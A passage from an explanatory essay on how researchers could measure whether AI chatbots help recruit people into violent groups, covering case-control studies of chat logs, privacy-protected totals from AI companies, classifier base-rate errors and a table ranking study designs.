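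But the odds ratio doesn't show that the conversations caused anyone to join. People who are already committed may be more likely to talk to a chatbot about it. Jaswant Singh Chail, for example, had his plan months before he created his chatbot companion. Dated messages would help if researchers also knew what the person believed at the start. The comparison group should come from the same town, age group and online communities, and ideally should have held similar views at the time. Investigators mostly have the phones of people they have caught, and careful recruits delete their messages. If police are more likely to catch people who confide in chatbots, the study will exaggerate the danger.

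Privacy is another obstacle. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper on public posts about schizophrenia that was retracted after forum members objected that nobody had asked for their consent. Private conversations with a chatbot deserve more protection than public posts, and the people in the comparison group would have done nothing wrong.

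AI companies could reduce the intrusion by analysing the logs themselves and releasing only totals, with a little random noise added so nobody can work out whether a particular person is in the data. Outside researchers could write the analysis in advance and check that the company ran it properly. The totals could show how many people have long conversations about extremist grievances, how often they return and whether the chatbot challenges them, which would estimate reach better than any survey can.

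A chatbot company's counts of recruitment conversations would be easy to misread. Suppose that 100 out of 10 million conversations involve recruitment, and that a classifier catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the rest. It would flag about 10,000 innocent conversations, and fewer than 1% of the conversations it flagged would involve recruitment. Researchers would have to check a sample by hand before reporting any total. Noise added to protect privacy can also hide very small counts, and the company has an interest in the result. The main limitation is that the company can't see what a person does after the conversation. Linking accounts to police records would fill that gap, but it might stop troubled people from confiding in a chatbot.

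The table ranks the study designs by how much they could show about AI's effect on people, starting with the most useful. None of them could measure how many people AI has recruited into violent groups.

| Rank | Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four-arm trial with a demanding lawful group | Whether AI gets people to join and stay, compared with a human, a text and no persuasion | Whether the effect carries over to violent groups |
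| 2 | Safeguard change assigned to accounts by lot | Whether the safeguard changes real conversations about extremism | What happens on other models, and who goes on to join |
| 3 | Randomized trial of talking sympathizers out of extremism | Whether AI can influence such people, and whether it does so better than a human | How well AI could push them the other way |
| 4 | Staggered release across regions | Whether recorded recruitment rises where a model arrives, if trends would otherwise match | Whether persuasion was the cause |
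| 5 | Case-control study of chat logs | Whether recruits had more such conversations beforehand than similar people | Whether the conversations made them join |
| 6 | Privacy-protected totals from AI companies | How many people have such conversations, and for how long | Whether the conversations change anyone |
| 7 | One conversation followed by questions about violence | Whether stated views change that day | Whether the change lasts or leads to action |
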